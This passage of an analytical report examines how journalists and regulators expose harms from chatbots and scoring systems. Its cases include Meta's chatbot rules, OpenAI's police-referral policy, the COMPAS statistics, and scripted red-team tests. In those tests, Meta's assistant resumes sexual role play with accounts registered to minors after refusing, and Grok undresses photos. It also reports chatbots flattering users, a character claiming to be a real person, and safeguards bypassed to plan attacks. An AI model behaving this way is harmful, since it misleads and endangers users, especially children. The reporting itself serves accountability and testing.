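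To estimate the effect of confiding in a chatbot, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't, preferably with the company's data. The logs are much better evidence of responses that are wrong regardless of the outcome. ChatGPT should not have written Rottenberg's note even if she had survived, and OpenAI can correct that fault without a study of causation.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

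A log also can't show whether a company wanted its chatbot to behave as it did. A leaked Meta rulebook, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, came close to showing this. It set out which replies staff should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained a copy of more than 200 pages.

Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and they marked as acceptable a reply that admired an eight-year-old's body. They did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says*.

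Events then moved quickly:

- **Early August 2025:** Reuters sent Meta questions about the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children.
- **14 August:** Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. Senators from both parties condemned the company the same day.
- **15 August:** Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry. His letter, printed in Senator Josh Hawley's office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), demanded every draft of the rules and evidence of who had changed them, by 19 September.
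- **25 August:** Forty-four attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children.
- **29 August:** Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them.
- **8 September:** Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, asked Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.
- **11 September:** The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots and limited harm to children.
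- **16 September:** Hawley's subcommittee heard testimony from Megan Garcia and from Adam Raine's father, Matthew.

A larger group of senators, led by the Democrat Brian Schatz, also wrote to Meta about the Reuters stories. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company had removed "erroneous" notes and that its policies prohibited sexual content about children, according to Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*.

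So many departments had approved the notes that it is hard to accept they were merely a mistake. Meta gave Axios a more persuasive explanation, that the document contained hundreds of examples from teams working through hypothetical cases. The rules show what Meta was prepared to permit, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations with children. *The Wall Street Journal* had already shown in April 2025 that the chatbots would have them with test accounts registered to minors.

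Reuters published a second story on 14 August that connected the rules to a conversation. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties, had died after a fall on his way to meet one of Meta's chatbot characters. In the chat log, the character told him it was real and gave him an address. Meta's rules did not forbid a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing a meeting. The log and the rules together are stronger evidence than either alone, because they tie one man's experience to a decision by the company.

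Reuters has a strong claim to credit for getting the passages removed. Meta's own staff had approved them, the company deleted them soon after a reporter asked about them, and nobody else outside Meta is known to have raised them. Meta revised the rules before Reuters published its story, although Markey (2025) wrote in his September letter that it had not done so until Reuters made them public. The earlier date makes the link to the reporter's questions clearer. When the story appeared, Meta had still not revised the passages that let chatbots give false medical information or help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

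Reuters deserves full credit for Hawley's inquiry, which he opened a day after publication and based on the reports. It deserves less credit in Markey's case, because he had already asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots and, by his account, the company disregarded him. The leak gave him better evidence for the same request. The Federal Trade Commission's orders covered companies unconnected to the Meta document, including those in the Setzer and Raine cases, so Reuters was at most one of several causes.

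Meta went further in January 2026, when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. Markey had requested something close to this more than two years earlier. At the time of the suspension, Meta was also about to go to trial in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit, which gave it another reason to act.

### What OpenAI's employees described

Employees can sometimes explain decisions that neither a log nor a rulebook covers. In November 2025 *The New York Times* published an investigation, which Khaleej Times carried as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, into why ChatGPT had begun to encourage some users' delusions. OpenAI held the conversations but had not seen how many were disturbing, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet looking for self-harm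 or psychological distress.

The investigation also described an argument over an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. In tests, users returned more often to a version that staff called HH. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried HH and warned that it flattered users too much, but managers released it anyway, according to a summary by The Decoder. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew it.

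OpenAI's safety researchers had also suggested that ChatGPT prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told the *Times* that some of the researchers' colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and badly designed. MIT Media Lab, which had worked on the study with OpenAI, reproduced that passage of the article. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

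Staff accounts like these are good evidence that a warning existed and that someone overruled it. They are weaker evidence of why it was overruled, because people who lose an argument tend to remember their own reasons better than the other side's. Some potential witnesses may also keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged departing staff from criticising the company.

### Tumbler Ridge

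On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25. Ten days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that months before the attack, OpenAI employees had worried about the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, and some had wanted to tell the police.

OpenAI confirmed that its systems had flagged the account in June 2025 and that it had banned the user but had not contacted the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company said the chats had not pointed to credible or imminent planning of an attack, which was its standard for referring a user to the police.

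Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, said he had contacted OpenAI "immediately" when he read the news reports. On 23 February he summoned the company's senior safety staff to Ottawa for a meeting the next day, as AFP reported in GMA Network's *Canada summons OpenAI over failure to report mass shooter*. Officials rarely name news coverage so directly as their reason for acting. OpenAI had given information to the police after the attack, but the minister evidently learned from the press about its earlier decision not to report the shooter.

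By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that it had changed its rules and would have reported the messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised further steps to meet the government's concerns. The *Journal* deserves much of the credit for those promises, but less for the changes OpenAI had already made, since the company called them recent and some may have come before the story.

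Nobody knows if a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker, who had a history of mental health problems, at home, so a report from OpenAI would have added to what police knew. The decision not to refer also looks worse in hindsight. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for similar conversations, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

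OpenAI has not accepted that it has a legal duty to warn. A woman suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That position is compatible with its new rule, because a company can choose to call the police without being liable when it doesn't, but it also means OpenAI could tighten or loosen the rule later without asking anyone.

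### The privacy cost of calling the police

A lower bar for police referrals means more innocent people will have their private conversations examined. Suppose 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or one in a million, are planning serious violence. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 810 people correctly and about 90,000 wrongly. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be planning violence.

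Human reviewers could clear most of the others. But if they wrongly reported 1 percent of the 90,000, police would receive the names of 900 innocent people along with those of the real planners. The innocent might include novelists, people venting about an employer and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

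Techdirt, a technology blog, had objected to this kind of monitoring before Tumbler Ridge. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said that staff could review chats about harming other people and refer them to the police. Techdirt argued that a reasonable demand for accountability had led the company to spy on its users. The objection is serious because people may stop telling a chatbot things they can't tell anyone else. However, OpenAI said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

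Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that conversations with an AI should have the same privacy as those with a therapist, according to Smith (2025). The comparison doesn't fully support secrecy, because many American states require or allow therapists to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone, a principle that California's highest court established in 1976. But a reviewer who has only the text of a chat has less information than a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding.

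The work also needs enough reviewers. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a report published by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, described a tiny group at OpenAI that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One source, called Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Like Facebook's moderators, she saw only her own share of the work.

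Arithmetic makes her account believable. If 100 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 25,000 a week. Even if they spent no time on threats of violence, that would cover less than 2 percent of the 1.35 million people who, OpenAI estimates, show signs of suicidal intent each week. Users could lose privacy to monitoring without getting much protection from it.

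### The states sue OpenAI

Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company and Altman of concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that within two weeks, several other states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety. British Columbia sued in September.

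On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that they shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The Arizona Attorney General's Office also emphasized deception in its title, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

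To hold OpenAI responsible for a death, a family generally has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. Accusing a company of deceiving consumers helps a state with this problem of causation, because the state can concentrate on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time. Internal warnings and employees' accounts are therefore especially useful to the states, while the chat logs serve as examples of what could go wrong.

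OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Six days before the states sued, the campaign group Common Sense Media called that product an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The group had no access to ordinary teenagers' chats either, so its tests show that the safeguards can fail but not how often they do.

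The press deserves only part of the credit for the state suits. Several allegations closely match what employees had told reporters, including the claim that OpenAI made its chatbot flattering to keep people using it. But the states could also draw on dozens of private lawsuits, whistleblowers, and OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also had a recent example to follow in the August settlement with Meta.

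The courts have not yet tested these allegations. If the cases proceed, the states can demand records that no reporter has obtained, such as those showing how many conversations OpenAI's software flagged and how many its staff read. A settlement could keep those numbers private.

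## Tests that reporters run on AI systems themselves

In a scripted test, a reporter uses an AI system under a planned identity or with planned inputs and records the result. Reporters can publish their method so that others can repeat the test, whereas a chat log records what a system told one person in a conversation that nobody can rerun under the same conditions. Reporters can also run these tests without relying on a leak or a grieving family, though using a false account may break a platform's terms and expose them to legal risk.

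### How a scripted test works

A careful test has seven steps:

1. Choose a claim to check. Birhane and colleagues say auditors should spell out the standard they are holding a system to. "The chatbot is unsafe" is too vague to test. "Accounts registered to 13-year-olds can't have sexual conversations" is specific enough.
2. Build the identity or the inputs, such as an account with a registered age, an advertisement or a photograph.
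3. Fix the script before seeing any answers. A reporter who rewords a request after every refusal will often get a bad answer eventually, and should then say how many attempts it took.
4. Repeat the test, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it remembers earlier chats, each repeat needs a new account.
5. Keep a comparison case, for example by giving the same inputs to a rival product.
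6. Save every output with its date, since the company may change the product the next day.
7. Put the result to the company, which may find a mistake in the test or promise a fix.

A retest after a promised fix should include the original inputs and some new ones, because a company can block the exact requests that a newspaper printed and leave the underlying fault unfixed.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

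ProPublica first tested Facebook's advertising system in October 2016 by placing one ad in Facebook's housing categories. The ad targeted people looking for a home and excluded anyone to whom Facebook had assigned an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later, although US law forbids housing ads that show a racial preference.

ProPublica soon clarified that the ad in its test was not for housing. The test therefore showed that the tool let a buyer exclude people by ethnic category, but not that Facebook would approve an illegal rental ad. Facebook replied that an "affinity" reflected the pages someone had liked and was not the same as race. It said that excluding a group has ordinary uses, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. That defence is reasonable for ads for products such as shampoo, but not for housing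 ads.

Two weeks later Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using ethnicity to target ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to catch such ads.

ProPublica tested that promise in November 2017. Its reporters invented a flat for rent in New York, which removed the weakness in the first test, and chose the same audience and exclusions as in 2016. Facebook approved the ad within minutes. The reporters then bought dozens more rental ads that excluded, among others, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school pupils and people interested in wheelchair ramps. ProPublica reported that Facebook approved every ad, all but one within three minutes. None triggered the screen where advertisers were supposed to certify that they were obeying the law.

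Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said its system had flagged millions of other ads. Both statements could be true if the fault affected only rental ads. But the results rule out a filter that missed only a few ads like these. If it had independently caught even half of them, the chance of missing 12 in a row would be 1 in 4,096, and ProPublica bought more than 12.

ProPublica generally forbids its reporters to impersonate anyone, but it made an exception because of the public interest in Facebook's ad system. It deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it.

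The US housing department began examining Facebook after the 2016 story but had closed its inquiry by the time of the retest. Fair housing groups sued the company in March 2018, and the department filed its own complaint that August. In June 2022 Meta settled with the Justice Department. It paid $115,054, which was the maximum penalty under the law and equal to about half a minute of its revenue that year. It also agreed to give up a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw housing ads.

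ProPublica has a strong claim to credit for Facebook's first promise, and its retest showed that Facebook had not kept that promise after the government had stopped investigating. It has a weaker claim to credit for the settlement. The government's case also covered the software that selects which members of a chosen audience see an ad, which ProPublica's purchases had not tested, and other people did nearly five years of legal work after the retest.

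### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to tell business owners about city rules. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, tested it with questions that had definite answers in city law, so the reporters could mark the replies right or wrong. In an exchange reprinted by Quartz, they asked if landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. The chatbot said no, although refusing such tenants has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions. It also said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash.

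After The Markup published its findings with the local site The City on 29 March 2024, a city spokesperson told Engadget that the chatbot's website clearly described it as a beta product and urged users to double-check its answers. A disclaimer is a poor defence for a service meant to save people from looking up the rules. The city's small business commissioner had said at a public event that month that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

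The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams said he had given the whole story to the team responsible and told them to fix the problems. Reporters checked again within days and found that the city had strengthened the warnings on the page, but the chatbot still gave false answers. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the page told users not to treat the replies as professional advice, but the chatbot told a reporter they could use it for professional business advice.

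The recheck also showed why reporters need to repeat a test. A lawyer had asked the chatbot if tenants could withhold rent when a landlord failed to make repairs, and posted its firm "no". The Markup asked the identical question twice, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer had posted. Outsiders could not tell whether the city was changing the chatbot or its answers varied by chance.

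The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. Refusing a question is safer than answering it wrongly but makes the service less useful.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February it was offline. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), Mamdani's spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the reporting and shown it to him as a possible saving. This is unusually direct evidence for the crediting test, but the reporting's effect also depended on politics. Adams had the same findings for almost two years and kept the chatbot. Mamdani had a $12 billion budget gap to explain, for which he blamed Adams, and the chatbot was a good example of waste, although scrapping it would close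 less than 0.01 percent of the gap.

### How many tries are enough

One wrong answer, like one wrongful arrest, proves that a system can fail but not how often it does. Reporters can also easily overrate a run of correct answers, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n*.

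| Clean tries in a row | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut gives 30 percent and becomes less accurate with so few tries.)

A reporter who retests a chatbot 30 times after a promised fix and sees no failures can't rule out a failure rate close to 10 percent. Even 300 tries without a failure can't rule out a rate of 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Companies that run millions of conversations a day can measure rates this low, but a newsroom usually can't.

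The rule also assumes that the tries are independent and resemble real use. A reporter who sends thirty versions of one question from one account in one afternoon may learn little more than from sending three. ProPublica's dozens of ads probably all ran into the same fault, so they were strong evidence that the filter wasn't working for rental ads that week, but they showed little about any other week.

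### Meta's chatbots and accounts registered to minors

*The Wall Street Journal* began testing Meta's chatbots in January 2025 after learning that some Meta employees were worried about them. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations, some from Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They tested both Meta AI, the company's main assistant, and characters that users had created.

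*Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that Meta's assistant took part in sexual role play with test accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. The assistant often refused or changed the subject at first, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The newspaper did not publish the share of conversations that went wrong.

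Meta called the tests manipulative and said that the use they described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The Day After AI's *Meta's AI Chatbots Face Scrutiny Over Inappropriate Interactions with Minors* reports Meta's figure that sexual content made up 0.02 percent of interactions with users under 18 over 30 days, or one in 5,000. At that rate, if a million teenagers had 100 interactions each in a month, 20,000 would still involve sexual content. Meta did the counting itself, and the actual number can't be calculated without the total number of interactions.

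Meta nevertheless changed its products before the story ran in April. It made a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and restricted explicit conversations in the celebrity voices it had licensed. When the *Journal* tested the assistant again in the last days before publication, it still often allowed romantic scenarios with a user who claimed to be under age. A sexualised character posing as a schoolgirl was still available two months after the newspaper had sent Meta transcripts of its conversations. The fix seems to have relied mainly on the age given at registration, which does not protect a child who has registered as an adult.

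A few days later, accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio, Meta's platform for user-made characters, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. The *Journal*'s own article reported that in late 2024, before the tests began, Mark Zuckerberg had approved barring teenagers from those characters, so the story may have hurried a decision that Meta had already made.

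The political response is easier to trace. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published a letter to Zuckerberg, dated three days after the story, that opened with the newspaper's findings. In May the attorneys general of 28 states (2025) asked Meta whether users under 18 could still have sexual or romantic role play with its chatbots. Nearly every footnote in their letter cites the *Journal*. Meta's leaked rules, which Reuters published that August, made "hypothetical" an even less accurate description of the newspaper's findings.

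### Grok after the new restrictions

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

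*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) describes a test of Grok's new restrictions by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They used clothed photographs of themselves and one another, so the test did not create sexual images of anyone outside the team. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not agreed to the changes, and sometimes added that a person was shy or had suffered abuse. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

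Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. This comparison is the best part of the design, because it shows that a chatbot could recognise and decline such requests. However, even if each rival had refused 55 requests, its true failure rate could still be about 5 percent.

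Grok's compliance rate fell from 82 percent to 67 percent between the two rounds. The fuller text of *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* in LexisNexis explains that Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed something or the difference was random. Reuters was right to be cautious, because even if Grok had not changed, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The second round matters more than the fall because it took place two weeks after the announcement, which gave X time to put its measures in place.

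X's statement concerned the account that posts images publicly, and Reuters found that this account no longer produced the earlier flood of images. The reporters got their images from the separate Grok chatbot, where the company had left the same ability available in private. Read narrowly, X's promise held, and X could have objected that Reuters tested something the company had not promised to fix. Grok's developer, xAI, did not make this argument and instead repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

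Most of the official action came before the Reuters story. California's attorney general had ordered xAI on 16 January to stop generating explicit images without consent, the European Commission had opened an investigation on 26 January, and 35 state attorneys general had written to the company. But the Reuters retest gave officials a reason to doubt that the problem was over, after Britain's media regulator had called X's announcement "a welcome development" and Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok.

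### Are the tests contrived?

Meta's complaint about manufactured conversations is partly correct. A reporter looking for failures will find more of them than an ordinary user, so such tests don't measure how often the public encounters failures. Headlines that say a chatbot "will" do something tend to obscure this limitation.

A company that advertises a safeguard has said which misuse it expects. Facebook's filter was meant to catch landlords who excluded people by race, so buying such an ad was the proper way to test it. The filter should work even if few advertisers try this. Meta told parents that its AI tools were available to everyone and came with guidelines on what they could produce. To check that assurance, a reporter has to use the tools as the children or adults it covers would.

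The strength of the objection also depends on how hard the tester pushed. The Markup asked a business chatbot ordinary business questions, so its test was not contrived. Reuters invented cruel stories, but millions of real images had already shown what users wanted from Grok. Meta has the strongest objection, because the *Journal*'s testers steered some conversations back after a refusal. But a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts" with a user who claimed to be 13. That is hard to reconcile with the company's suggestion that people would have to spend hours manipulating it.

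Testers could settle much of this argument by publishing how many conversations failed without any pushing from the tester and how many attempts it took to produce the other failures.

### Teenagers' accounts and covert government tests

Other organisations use the same method, sometimes with more staff and time than a newsroom. In 2025, Common Sense Media tested chatbots with teenagers' accounts. According to Education Week (2025), Meta said the tests came before important updates, and OpenAI said the assessment did not reflect its safeguards, which included notifications to parents. A year later, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether those notifications worked.

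The institute had a design that few reporters manage. It had already run a large set of prompts on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, so it ran them again after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the share of responses to those prompts that included each kind of help:

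| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

These results are more mixed than the institute's rating of "unacceptable risk" suggests. The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, and on depression prompts the rate dropped from 63 percent to 3 percent. The three-point fall in responses offering any resource could easily be due to chance. The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences.

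In another test, of parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis then talked to ChatGPT for between a few minutes and an hour, and no parent's account received an alert. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This objection is better than Meta's because it identifies a specific flaw in the set-up. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reported that alerts had also failed well beyond that window.

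The significance of a run with no alerts depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were 12, the result would be compatible with a system that sends an alert up to about 22 percent of the time. If there were only six, it would be compatible with a rate of up to 39 percent. Either would be a bad result for a feature that parents may rely on in an emergency, but neither shows that alerts never work on new accounts. The institute did receive four alerts in its longer tests.

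OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. That could happen even if each response had become less likely to include one, for example because more teenagers were discussing a crisis. OpenAI would have to publish the number of such conversations to settle the point. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from the makers of some of the products it rates. This possible conflict of interest would, if anything, have given the institute a reason to be lenient in this case.

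The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), the GAO reported on 18 November that its investigators had got all four to produce plans for violent attacks, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The investigators did not give every system the same task, so the results can't be used to rank them. Because the danger is so severe, it matters a lot that anyone can get past the safeguards, even if few users would try.

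The companies mostly replied that they were continuing to improve their protections. The GAO did its tests at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, so its findings had a legislator's attention, which a newspaper with the same findings might not have had. Hassan is due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI.

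## Statistical analysis of scoring systems used by governments

Some government systems score everyone they process, and the agency records the scores. A reporter who obtains thousands of these scores can calculate how often the system flags members of each group, which individual stories can't show. If the records also cover what people did afterwards, the reporter can work out how often the flags were wrong. A reporter who obtains the model, the program that turns a person's details into a score, can change one detail at a time and see how the score changes. Reporters rarely get all of this for one system, which limits what they can claim.

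### Machine Bias

COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It uses 137 questions, such as whether a parent went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of them is about race. In Broward County, Florida, judges received the scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, opened with two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, was rated 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools and was rated 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. A pair like this proves little, because anyone with thousands of cases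 can find two in which the scores were badly wrong.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters assembled the full set of cases they used as evidence. Through a records request to the sheriff's office, they obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, 11,757 of whom were scored at the pretrial stage. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

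They counted people as reoffenders if they went to jail on a new charge within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated anything above that as higher risk. For the defendants they could follow for two years, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
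| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (higher scores among people with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low scores among people with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (new arrests among people with higher scores) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score from COMPAS. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to have been given a lower-risk score.

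ProPublica also used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. Race wasn't among the scoring formula's inputs, so the remaining gap probably came from factors that ProPublica's model left out, such as education and employment, or from its grouping of ages into three broad bands.

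### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a statement under the company's later name, rejects the conclusion of racial bias outright.

The company's main argument rests on the predictive values. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so a given score should mean the same risk for every defendant. COMPAS did fairly well by this standard, since 63 percent of the higher-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 59 percent of the higher-scoring white defendants. If anything, a higher score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

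Northpointe also complained that the reporters had set the threshold too low by including medium scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only high scores widened the gap, and that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score. It conceded one error, overlapping dates for 4 of 10,985 defendants, which was too small to matter.

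### Why the two standards conflict

Within a year, two groups of academics had proved that a tool generally can't meet both standards. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that links the quantities in dispute:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value, at least one of their error rates must differ.

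Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who don't | 200 | 80 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

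People the tool flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a non-reoffender in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Those mistakes are also spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

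A developer could instead aim for Group B's error rates in both groups. The tool would then flag 300 reoffenders and 50 other people in Group A, so its flags would be right 86 percent of the time in that group, compared with 60 percent in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged defendants from Group A more harshly than those from Group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. It set three conditions. Each score must mean the same risk in both groups, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to human judges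 as much as to software, although nobody had measured the error rates of Broward's judges for comparison.

In the data Chouldechova used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 38 percent. The actual rates were 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, so the difference in reoffending rates can account for most of the gap. Even a formula that uses only age produces a similar gap in these data.

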